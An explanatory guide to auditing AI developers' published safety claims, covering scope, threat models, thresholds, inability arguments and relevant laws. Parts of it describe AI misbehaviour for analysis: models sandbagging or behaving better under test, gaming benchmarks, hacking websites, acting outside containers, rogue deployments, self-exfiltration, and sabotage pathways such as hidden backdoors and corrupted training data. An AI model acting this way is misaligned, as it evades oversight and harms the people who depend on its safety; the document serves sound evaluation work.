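# How to evaluate claims about AI system safety: scope, threat models, thresholds and elicitation

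## What a safety claim is and how an audit of one proceeds

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish documents about the harm those models could do. The documents include test results, descriptions of protective measures, and conclusions, such as that a model cannot help an untrained person make a biological weapon, or that the risk of releasing it is low. Regulators, customers and journalists rely on these conclusions, but most of them cannot repeat the tests. To audit a safety claim is to check whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. The auditor works from what the developer has published and does not run new tests on the model.

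A safety claim is a statement that asserts or implies that an AI system's risk is acceptable for some decision, such as release. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) defines the term similarly and includes implicit claims. A company that publishes a scorecard of refusal rates makes a safety claim if the scorecard leads readers to think the risk is under control. A company's promise to hold a model back until its safeguards are good enough is also a safety claim, about the company's own procedures.

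### Four kinds of claim

Samadi lists nine types of claim, including claims about governance and monitoring. Most claims developers make about a model itself are of four types.

The simplest is that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it concluded that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. (METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research.)

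A developer may instead claim that the model is not inclined to do harm, regardless of whether it could. "Safer than its predecessor" is usually this kind of claim. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company uses the phrase, it means that the new model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Those tests measure how a model tends to respond to a given input, so a model could pass all of them and still be fully capable of the harm.

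Another kind of safety claim is that safeguards stop the harm. A safeguard is any measure that reduces risk, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests or running a filter that blocks them. The security company Gray Swan publishes results on how well safeguards work in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026, Gray Swan gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 1.4% for chemical misuse, which is the chance that a single attempt at a jailbreak (a prompt or conversation designed to defeat the safeguards) succeeds.

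The last kind of claim is about residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. For example, in October 2025 Anthropic judged that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

The kind of safety claim determines what an auditor should check. A claim that a model lacks an ability fails if the testers did not try hard enough to elicit it. A claim about the model's inclinations fails if the model recognizes a test and behaves better during it. Safeguards that withstood the testers may fail against a more patient attacker, and a judgment that residual risk is low inherits every weakness in the findings it relies on. Once a model improves enough to do the dangerous thing, its developer can no longer claim inability and has to argue from inclination and safeguards, which are harder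 to establish.

### The documents that carry claims

Developers write most of the documents an auditor will read. A system card, which some companies call a model card or model report, usually comes out with a new model and describes the model's abilities, the tests run on it and its safeguards. In a periodic risk report, a developer argues for its assessment of how large the risks are from all its current models, including those it uses only internally. Anthropic published one in February 2026 and updated it in May.

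A frontier safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. As Samadi describes it, OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Companies revise these policies often (Google DeepMind issued four versions between May 2024 and April 2026), so an auditor has to find the version that was in force when the developer made the claim. Frameworks also consist largely of promises, and a promise to run a test is not evidence that the developer ran it.

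A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. Researchers have published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. The template starts with the ways an attack could cause harm, then covers the choice of proxy tasks (safe, measurable tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones), the test conditions, and finally the results. Of the four documents, the template makes the auditor's work easiest, because the developer has to write down steps that a system card often leaves to the reader.

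Outside evaluators supply some of the evidence. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with such evaluators, amid questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix problems they find before publication. That is reasonable for a security flaw, but readers then need to know whether a published finding describes the model before or after the fix.

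### Three questions that readers confuse

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a system is safe, whether it was tested well, and whether the published evidence supports the published claim. The answers can differ for the same model.

Public documents rarely contain enough information to settle whether an AI system is safe. Suppose a developer releases a small, weak model and says only that "this model poses no biological risk." The claim is probably true, but the developer has given readers nothing to check, so an auditor would find it unsupported rather than false.

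Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests judging safety tests like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. In her example from biology, a paper reports that a treatment suppresses production of a protein, based on a blot showing less of it in treated cells. But a blot shows only how much protein is present, and it would look the same if the treatment made cells break the protein down faster.

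Many safety tests also measure the same thing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to recover the full score. A developer that lists eight good benchmark scores has therefore provided much less than eight independent pieces of evidence.

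The audit itself addresses the last question, whether the published evidence supports the published claim. It may not, even when the tests are good, because a developer can report them selectively. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on nine components, with 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on the limitations of the evaluation (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25). They scored lowest on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and on how the developer chose and paid them (0.15). These reports predate the laws described below, so practice may have improved since. The grades also measure only the reporting, not the quality of the tests or of their review. A report that said nobody had reviewed the work, and justified this, would have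 earned full marks for the review component.

How far evidence can fall short of a claim is clearest in an example from *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an undated online essay. A charity runs an AI agent that handles donor records, and in 10,000 tests the agent never leaks one. Four claims might follow:

1. The testers saw no leak in those 10,000 tests.
2. The model passed the evaluation.
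3. The system will not leak donor data in use.
4. The system cannot leak donor data.

The tests establish only the first two claims. For the third, if the tests are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, zero failures in *n* trials puts the failure rate below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Here that bound is 0.03%, which still allows up to 300 leaks in a million uses. If the tests are not a random sample, and tests written in advance seldom are, the bound no longer applies. No number of clean tests can establish the fourth claim, which needs a different kind of evidence, such as proof that the agent has no access to the records at all.

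### The order of an audit

Samadi proposes a sequence of steps that puts scoring at the end. In outline it runs as follows.

1. Identify the claim. The auditor writes down the exact statement and its kind. Titles can mislead at this point. The index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) is called a "Safety Index", but it measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A high score supports a claim about refusals and very little about, say, an agent that deletes files it was told to keep.
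2. Fix the object and scope. This means the model version, the product or interface, the tools the model can use, and whatever the developer excludes. "Our models are safe" has no object definite enough to audit.
3. Map the claim to a threat model, an account of how the harm could come about: who causes it, by which steps, using which capability, and how bad it is.
4. Locate the threshold, the result that would have changed the developer's decision. If no result would have delayed release or added a safeguard, the test describes the model but has no bearing on the decision.
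5. Check elicitation, baseline and safeguard status. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the best a model can do. The baseline is whatever the developer compares the result with, such as experts or novices without AI. Safeguard status is whether the testers had the refusals and filters switched on or off.
6. Score the claim. Published rubrics, Samadi's among them, turn the findings into points.

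Scoring comes last because a test result has no fixed meaning until the other steps are done. For example, Gray Swan's 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra could support a claim about casual misuse but undermine one about determined misuse, because it is the chance of a break within one attempt. If the threat model is a determined person who tries 50 times, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.014)^50, or about 51%. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which Gray Swan reported at 5.7% on the same benchmark, it would be about 95%. These figures are only illustrations, since real attempts are not independent: attackers learn from failure, and some requests may never get through.

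The remaining steps could again change how an auditor interprets the 1.4% figure. The auditor would want to know whether a "break" means that the model gave usable help or only that it failed to refuse, and how much that help adds to what a web search would find. Without a threshold, it is also unclear whether 1.4% is a pass. Someone who judged the figure before taking these steps would have had to guess the answers, and would probably have made guesses that fit their first impression of the figure.

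### What the law requires

Until recently all such claims were voluntary. In the United States the main change is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on "large" ones with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law firm DWT (2025) pointed out that a developer that already puts this information in its system card has complied.

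SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation; an earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The ban covers every frontier developer, but the penalty clause names only large ones. "Catastrophic" refers only to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. SB 53 sets no standard for how good the tests must be, so a developer can comply fully while making a claim that an auditor would call poorly supported.

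New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California added two laws on auditing in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, after which unregistered persons may not conduct "covered" audits. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, whereas an audit of a safety claim checks a published claim against its evidence.

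The AI Act is the binding law in the European Union. Providers of general-purpose AI can show that they comply with it by following the voluntary Code of Practice or by other means, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) concerns only the few providers whose models the Act treats as posing systemic risk, according to the European Commission. A company that signs up to this chapter writes a safety framework and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, so much of the European evidence goes to a regulator and not to the public.

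The Act's duties for these providers began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

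## Fixing what the claim covers

Most published safety claims are too short to audit as they stand. Before weighing any evidence, an auditor should rewrite the claim in a full form:

> This version of this system, with these tools and safeguards, in this deployment and period, poses at most this risk of this harm, with this confidence.

Whether a claim is true can depend on how this form is filled in. A chatbot without tools cannot delete a company's files, but the same model running as an agent might. A filter on the public product does not restrict staff who use the model without it. The form includes the words "at most" because a safety claim sets an upper limit on risk, and a developer that has measured one small risk has not shown that the others are small.

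The auditor fills in the form from the developer's own words and marks a field blank if the developer said nothing about it. Filling it with a guess, even a sensible one, would mean checking a claim the developer did not make.

### Rewriting one sentence

In its pre-release assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded: "We therefore assess overall alignment risk as very low." Alignment risk is, roughly, the risk that a model pursues ends its developer did not intend. Anthropic's reasons were that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already rated as very low risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying properties. The conclusion and the reasons fill in the form as follows.

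| Part of the form | What the passage supplies | What stays blank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version | Claude Opus 5 | Which snapshot Anthropic tested, and whether it released the same one |
| Tools and safeguards | Nothing | What the model can reach, and what limits it |
| Deployment | Nothing | Public use, use inside Anthropic, or both |
| Period | Nothing | How long the rating holds |
| Risk | "Very low" | A probability or a range |
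| Harm | "Alignment risk" | Which outcomes count |
| Confidence | No lower than for earlier models | How confident Anthropic was about those |

An auditor would next look for the missing parts elsewhere in the document and in the developer's standing policy. The harm is probably one described in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sabotage by an AI system that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The period may be three to six months, because Anthropic promises a new risk report that often.

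The probability is harder to find. Anthropic's 2025 rating of "very low" risk for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 does not give one. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic explained "very low" by saying that the models posed no "significant risk", which is also a qualitative description.

With the policy's help, the claim now reads:

> Claude Opus 5 [which snapshot?], with [which tools?] and [which safeguards?], in [public use, internal use or both?], from its release until Anthropic's next risk report [presumably], poses at most a very low [what probability?] risk of sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe [if this is what "alignment risk" means]. Anthropic has about as much confidence in this claim as it had in its ratings of earlier models [how much?].

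The result is clumsy, but an auditor can check evidence against it. If all the evidence comes from tests on the public product, for example, it supports the claim for public use but not for internal use.

What each claim covers also matters when two claims seem to disagree. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its August risk report, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Opus 5's rating was "very low". The two ratings may be consistent, since the August one covers other models, including one that Anthropic uses only internally. But the incidents might be a reason to worry about Opus 5 too, and because neither rating comes with a probability, nobody outside the company can tell how far apart they are.

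### Which system

Readers take the version for granted more often than any other part of the form. Developers test snapshots of a model during training, and the last rounds of training can change both what the model can do and what it refuses. A test on an earlier snapshot is evidence about the released model only if there is an argument that later training did not matter. An auditor should look for a version name or date next to each result, and for a statement that the developer repeated the important tests at the end of training.

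One name can also cover several models. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues found in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* that OpenAI's GPT-5 system card mainly details two of the system's six models and configurations, so a claim that "GPT-5" is safe has better support for those two than for the other four.

Fable 5 presents the opposite problem. According to Anthropic, filters detect when someone is using Fable 5 for cybersecurity work and switch the conversation to an older model, Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. Those scores measure the two models and the filters as one system, so they are weak evidence of what an attacker could do after getting past the filters.

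Safety claims can also change between versions of a report. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 has versions dated February 11 and March 3, 2026. METR (2026) reviewed both and published an account of how its two reviews differ. An auditor who compares the review of one version with the text of the other could easily report a disagreement that Anthropic had already resolved.

### Coverage dates and unreleased models

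Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is good for practicing the remaining parts of the form because its scope follows written rules. Anthropic published it on August 14, but it describes the company's models and actions as of July 15, its coverage date. That 30-day gap is the longest the policy allows. A report may mention later events, but Anthropic does not promise to mention all of them, so coverage of Opus 5, which came out after July 15, is not guaranteed.

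The rules cover every model that is publicly available on the coverage date. They cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that it could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in an earlier report. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this condition.

In August the rules mattered because of an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the company's disclosures, Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic plans to keep it for internal use. On a test of how well models can substitute for the company's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Interpreting "Anthropic's models" as only the ones on sale would have left out the higher-scoring model.

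The scope rules still leave gaps. Anthropic decides for itself which internal models pose significantly greater risks. When it finds one between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, counted from that determination, not from when its staff start using the model. Staff could therefore use an internal model for some time before any public claim covers it.

Anthropic also limited the harms it assessed to misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz thought it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the main threat models, and a reader who sees a low overall rating should know that they were left out. The report also covers risks only from present models, although it considers how a misaligned model today could corrupt its successors.

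### Use that the claim leaves out

Much of what an AI company does with its models is not public. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed several cybersecurity incidents involving its models, and US Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote to ask about them. In a second letter that September, he complained that the company had not said how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorized container, the restricted environment it is supposed to stay in. Without that number, test results from the public product cannot support a claim about the company's models in general.

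A claim may also leave out users who are neither the public nor employees, such as contractors. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters were off for these chats from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August report, but its February report had come out while the filters were still off. An auditor working in February could not have discovered the missing filters from public documents, but the deployment blank in the form would at least have led the auditor to ask who could use the models without them.

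### Claims stretched to later models

Developers release models faster than anyone can assess them from scratch, so they often apply an old conclusion to a new model. Anthropic did this openly in 2025, when it argued that its rating of Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a specified scope. This is reasonable if the conditions are explicit and someone checks each new model against them.

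The risk is greater when each model gets its rating by comparison with the last one, as Opus 5 did with Fable 5. Suppose a developer's tests miss any increase in a dangerous ability smaller than 20%. Five models in a row could each pass as "not meaningfully more capable than its predecessor", and the fifth could still be about 2.5 times as capable as the model the developer originally assessed (1.2^5 ≈ 2.49). An auditor should find the last model that was fully assessed and compare the new model with it directly.

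### Absolute and added risk

"Low risk" can mean that harm is unlikely, or that the model adds little to the risk already posed by other companies' models. Anthropic calls an argument for the second a marginal risk analysis.

Suppose an AI-assisted attack has a 2% chance of happening in a given year, ten developers offer equally capable models, and attackers can easily switch between them. Each developer can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own model would barely change that risk, so all ten can make the argument while the risk stays at 2%. A company deciding whether to release a model can sensibly consider how much risk the model would add, but added risk does not measure the total danger to the public.

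Anthropic's current policy commits it to assessing the absolute risk from each threat and acknowledging when that risk is significant, even if its own contribution is small. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it has to explain how its models and protections compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If marginal risk is a major part of the justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, have to approve the report. These rules make it easier to spot when Anthropic's reports substitute marginal risk for absolute risk. For developers without such rules, the auditor has to look for phrases like "beyond existing tools" and ask what the absolute figure would be.

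Comparison with a developer's own earlier models has the same weakness. Khuu and colleagues extracted 22 safety requirements from the GPT-5 system card, and nine of them are defined relative to previous models, such as hallucinating less or resisting jailbreaks at least as well. A model can meet all nine and still be unsafe if the previous models were unsafe too.

### "No evidence of" and "evidence of no"

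"We found no evidence that the model does X" describes the result of a search. How much it implies about the model depends on how likely the search was to find X if the model does it.

Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some hidden bad behavior. If the tests would catch the behavior 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2.4%. If they would catch it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 16.7%. In general, if *p* is the starting probability and *d* is the chance of detection, a clean result lowers the probability to p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). Developers who report a clean result should therefore also estimate *d*, because readers need it to judge how much the result lowers the probability.

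Searches for misbehavior can miss even conspicuous cases. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during testing and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review its old tests. Until that review, the company could have truthfully said that it had no evidence of such behavior. This matters especially for the August report, whose misalignment argument relies on models being unlikely to misbehave without leaving traces.

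### From one model to a whole company

Several of these problems come from assessing a single model when it is released. By then, staff may have been using it for months, and a more capable successor may already be running internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed companies instead. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR then assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

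Its conclusion fits the full form better than most:

> Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, the most capable AI agents in use inside four companies, under those companies' own monitoring and security, plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust.

The finding about rogue deployments specifies the system, safeguards, deployment, period and harm, though "plausibly" still doesn't give a probability. METR says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that repeated assessments of a company look much more promising for misalignment risk than assessments of single models at release. That seems right for this kind of risk, because whether a rogue agent succeeds depends on the company's monitoring and on who would investigate, and a model's test scores don't measure either. Dating the finding also helps, because METR expected rogue deployments to become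 considerably more robust within months.

The approach has drawbacks. METR's conclusion covers the four companies together, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them, so readers cannot tell whether one was much worse than the rest, and a customer choosing a model learns little. Companies could also leave the exercise silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information, and they could redact or anonymize details about themselves. METR noted redactions only where it thought they mattered a lot to its conclusions. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements.

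### What happens when researchers trace claims

Two studies give a sense of how often developers' claims come with the evidence they need.

Khuu and colleagues worked through the GPT-5 system card by hand. They counted as a claim any statement about what the system can or cannot do, or about a threat that OpenAI had mitigated. Two annotators, one specializing in AI safety practices and the other in machine learning, collected the claims. They settled disagreements with a third expert in about ten hours of meetings over three weeks. The card does not list its requirements, so the team inferred from each claim the requirement it seemed meant to satisfy. They identified 74 claims and 22 implicit requirements.

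The evidence was very uneven. Of the 74 claims, 29 concerned one requirement, on chemical and biological capabilities. Even there, the case for biology was much fuller than the case for chemistry, and half of the evidence concerned safeguards. Only one claim supported the fairness requirement, a score on a bias benchmark called BBQ, and the card did not define fairness. The requirement on emotional dependence was a plan for future research, so no result could show that GPT-5 met it. Seven claims each supported the same eight requirements, so a flaw in any one of those claims would weaken the support for all eight.

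These counts describe one document, and the researchers reconstructed the requirements themselves. At least one looks wrong, because it requires GPT-5 to "maximize its self-improvement capabilities", although OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a danger. Anyone who fills in details a developer left out can make the same mistake, which is another reason to mark those details as missing instead.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale aligned with OECD principles. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and from 24 reports by HELM, a benchmarking project.

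| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 412 claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

The uncertainty interval for the 38.1% runs from 33.5% to 42.8%. Safety claims are only part of the sample, so the interval around their 26.3% would be wider. The figure is also a poor guide to any particular company, because model cards on Hugging Face come from many kinds of developers. An unsubstantiated claim may also still be true. But it is worrying that safety claims are supported less often, since they are the claims for which readers most need support.

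### Whether it is too early to audit

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" companies' claims about loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape or undermine human oversight. She finds that these claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There are also no settled methods for measuring the risk. For example, a model may do well on an alignment benchmark only because it learned in training to game the benchmark.

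She concludes that the field most needs much more concrete evidence. Outside investigators should form hypotheses about the risk, find ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying data as they can. Companies could then copy what works, independent scientists could help set standards, and outsiders could judge whether the evaluators did a good job.

The example of Opus 5 supports her, because even a careful reader can't derive a number from "very low". Outside reviewers face the same limit when they see only the developer's argument. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the internal version of the August report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of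 their conclusions, but they could assess only the evidence that Anthropic had chosen to write down.

Her objection is weaker as a reason not to audit. Companies are already releasing models based on these claims, and regulators and customers have to respond to them before better evidence arrives. An audit from published documents also takes little work compared with a new investigation, and the items it leaves blank form a list of the evidence that somebody should produce. For Opus 5, that list would start with the tested snapshot, the internal uses and a probability.

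Publishing more evidence doesn't remove the need for auditing either. If outsiders are to judge the evaluators, as Cotra wants, someone has to audit the evaluators' conclusions against their evidence. METR's own report needs such an audit because METR let companies withdraw silently and, by its own account, sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

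Her objection also applies less well outside loss of control. Claims about misuse are often more specific, with a named harm and a measured rate of successful jailbreaks, so an auditor can sometimes reach a verdict on them. For loss of control, an auditor today will often have to conclude that nobody can verify the claim as written. The auditor should record that conclusion and name the missing evidence rather than give a middling score, which readers would take to mean that someone had checked the claim and found it partly supported.

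## Mapping the claim to a threat model

After writing out what a claim covers, an auditor maps it to a threat model. A usable threat model has five parts: the actor, the steps, the capability those steps require, the target, and the severity of the result.

A list of risk categories can't replace one. "Cyber risk" covers both a teenager who defaces a school's website and a government that shuts down another country's power grid. A model could be a great help to the teenager and no use to the government, so a test result might refute a claim of low cyber risk for one and leave it standing for the other. Compare this threat model:

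> A criminal group with ordinary technical skills uses the model to break into a regional hospital's network and disable its records, forcing the hospital to turn patients away for two weeks.

An auditor can now ask what such a group can already do, which steps it would find hard, and whether any of the developer's tests cover those steps.

People who retell a safety claim can easily leave out how severe the harm in question is. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) said that one threat model in Anthropic's August risk report, in which AI models tamper with an organization's systems or decisions, covered "smaller hazards". The threat model actually covers tampering that raises the odds of a catastrophe, so readers of the article would have thought the new "low" rating was for something much milder.

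### One attack in stages

The hospital attack has roughly five stages. For each one, the table gives an invented probability that the group succeeds without AI and shows whether a "capture the flag" test involves that stage. In such a test, a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of this kind that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5.

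| Stage | Chance without AI | Does the test touch it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a vulnerable hospital | 80% | No |
| Get into its network | 5% | Yes |
| Reach the systems that matter | 20% | Yes |
| Disable the records | 50% | No |
| Keep the hospital from recovering quickly | 50% | No |

If each figure is the chance of success given that the earlier stages succeeded, the group's overall chance is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.2%. A model that raises the chance of getting in from 5% to 50% makes the attack ten times as likely to succeed. A model that picks the hospital perfectly, raising that figure from 80% to 100%, increases the overall chance only to 0.25%. A good score on a test of breaking in would therefore matter much more here than a good score on a test of choosing targets.

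The untested stages also affect the risk. A model that doesn't help with breaking in but makes the last two stages certain to succeed would quadruple the risk, and the capture-the-flag test would not detect this. An auditor should therefore list the stages first, then write each of the developer's tests next to the stage it applies to. Stages without a test stay blank, as missing details do when the auditor rewrites the claim.

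### The inability argument

Most claims that a model cannot do something dangerous rest on the same argument, whether or not the developer writes it out:

1. The harm requires capability C.
2. Any model with C would be able to pass proxy task T.
3. If the model could pass T, the testers would have gotten it to do so.
4. The model failed T.
5. Therefore the model lacks C and cannot cause the harm.

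The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues (2024) is a detailed version of this argument. It breaks the claim that a model's cyber capabilities do not pose an unacceptable risk into narrower claims, so an auditor can point to the exact step that lacks evidence. Goemans and colleagues offered the template as a proof of concept, and it does not make any of the premises true.

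**The harm requires C.** This fails if there is another way to cause the harm. The hospital's attackers may not need a model that can break into networks if the model can write a message that tricks an employee into giving up a password. Mowshowitz had a similar worry about Anthropic's revised threshold for novel biological weapons, which considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He thought this was a reasonable main scenario but did not want it to be the only one.

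**Any model with C would pass T.** This holds only if T is no harder than the dangerous task. Anyone who can drive a bus through a city can drive a car around a parking lot, so a person who fails in the parking lot cannot drive the bus. But failing a bus test does not show that a person cannot drive a car. A difficult task is therefore a bad proxy for this argument, though test designers may prefer one because models take longer to master it. A model might fail an elaborate puzzle about network security and still manage an ordinary break-in.

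According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. The argument fails if there is a path to the harm that the testers did not foresee and that does not go through the proxy. Passing T does not prove that a model is dangerous, because success at the proxy may not be sufficient for success at the dangerous task.

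The assumption of adequate elicitation is that the testers would have gotten the model to pass if it could. A later section covers how to check this.

Even the claim that a model failed a task can be unclear. If a model solves a task in 2 of 50 attempts, an attacker who keeps trying would probably succeed, even though the average score of 4% looks like failure. A task can also be broken, so that no model could pass it.

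Small doubts about the premises add up. If an auditor is 90% sure of each of the four, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9^4, or about 66%. The conclusion might still be true, but the argument alone does not justify more confidence than that. A developer that reports only the failed test has given evidence for one of the four premises.

### When the AI is the actor

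Barnett and Thiergart argue that these premises are much harder to justify when the threat is an AI system acting on its own than when it is a person misusing one.

With misuse, testers only have to do as well as human attackers. They can ask people who know how attackers work and give themselves advantages that attackers lack. For example, they can use a version of the model without refusal training, or train it further on the task, while the public gets only monitored access. If testers with those advantages cannot get the model to do the task, an ordinary user probably can't either. Barnett and Thiergart think the premises are potentially justifiable in this case, although well-resourced attackers such as governments make them harder to justify.

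There is no such limit when the threat is an AI system acting on its own, so testers have to find something close to the most the model can do, and they may not know the best ways to bring it out. The model may find routes to harm that people have missed, or deliberately do badly on the test. It may also take a known route in a way that doesn't require the skill the proxy measures. For example, a developer worried that a model could copy itself to an outside computer might test whether it can rent a server and install itself there. A model that fails this test could still get out by persuading an employee to move its files for a routine-sounding reason.

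Claims about future models need even more assumptions. Developers often rely on tests of precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only if the precursors come first and the gap is long enough for testers to detect them in time. They concluded in 2024 that nobody could rigorously justify either assumption.

They want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to halt development if the justifications are inadequate. Applied strictly, this policy would probably have stopped work on frontier models at the time, since they also believed many of the assumptions could not be justified well. An auditor can use their list of assumptions without accepting the policy.

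### Anthropic's misalignment argument

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good example of a threat model where the AI is the actor. It takes up more than a third of the 186 pages, and it supplies all five parts. The actor is a model with extensive access to an organization's systems. The targets are Anthropic itself, other AI developers and governments. The severity is a higher risk of catastrophe later on, for instance because a model altered the results of safety research. The capability that matters most is acting without getting caught. For the steps, Anthropic describes eight pathways:

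1. The model quietly puts less effort into safety research in general.
2. It sabotages particular pieces of safety research.
3. It hides backdoors in code to help later misaligned models.
4. It corrupts the training data of later models.
5. It copies itself out of the company and operates independently.
6. It keeps an unauthorized copy running inside the company.
7. It undermines research at another major AI developer.
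8. It undermines decisions in a major government.

Anthropic then divides the total risk into risk from misalignment that arises by itself and causes harm through one of the eight pathways, risk from other pathways, and risk from deliberately engineered misalignment. In Claim 7, Anthropic argues that its threat modeling is sufficient, which is supposed to keep the risk from other pathways low. In Claim 8, it argues that the risk from engineered misalignment is low.

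For the eight pathways, Anthropic asks two things about each kind of misalignment. One is whether it is known, meaning that there is reason to think it exists. The other is whether it is pervasive or context-dependent. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so it should turn up in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. The risk from each kind is then a product:

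> risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

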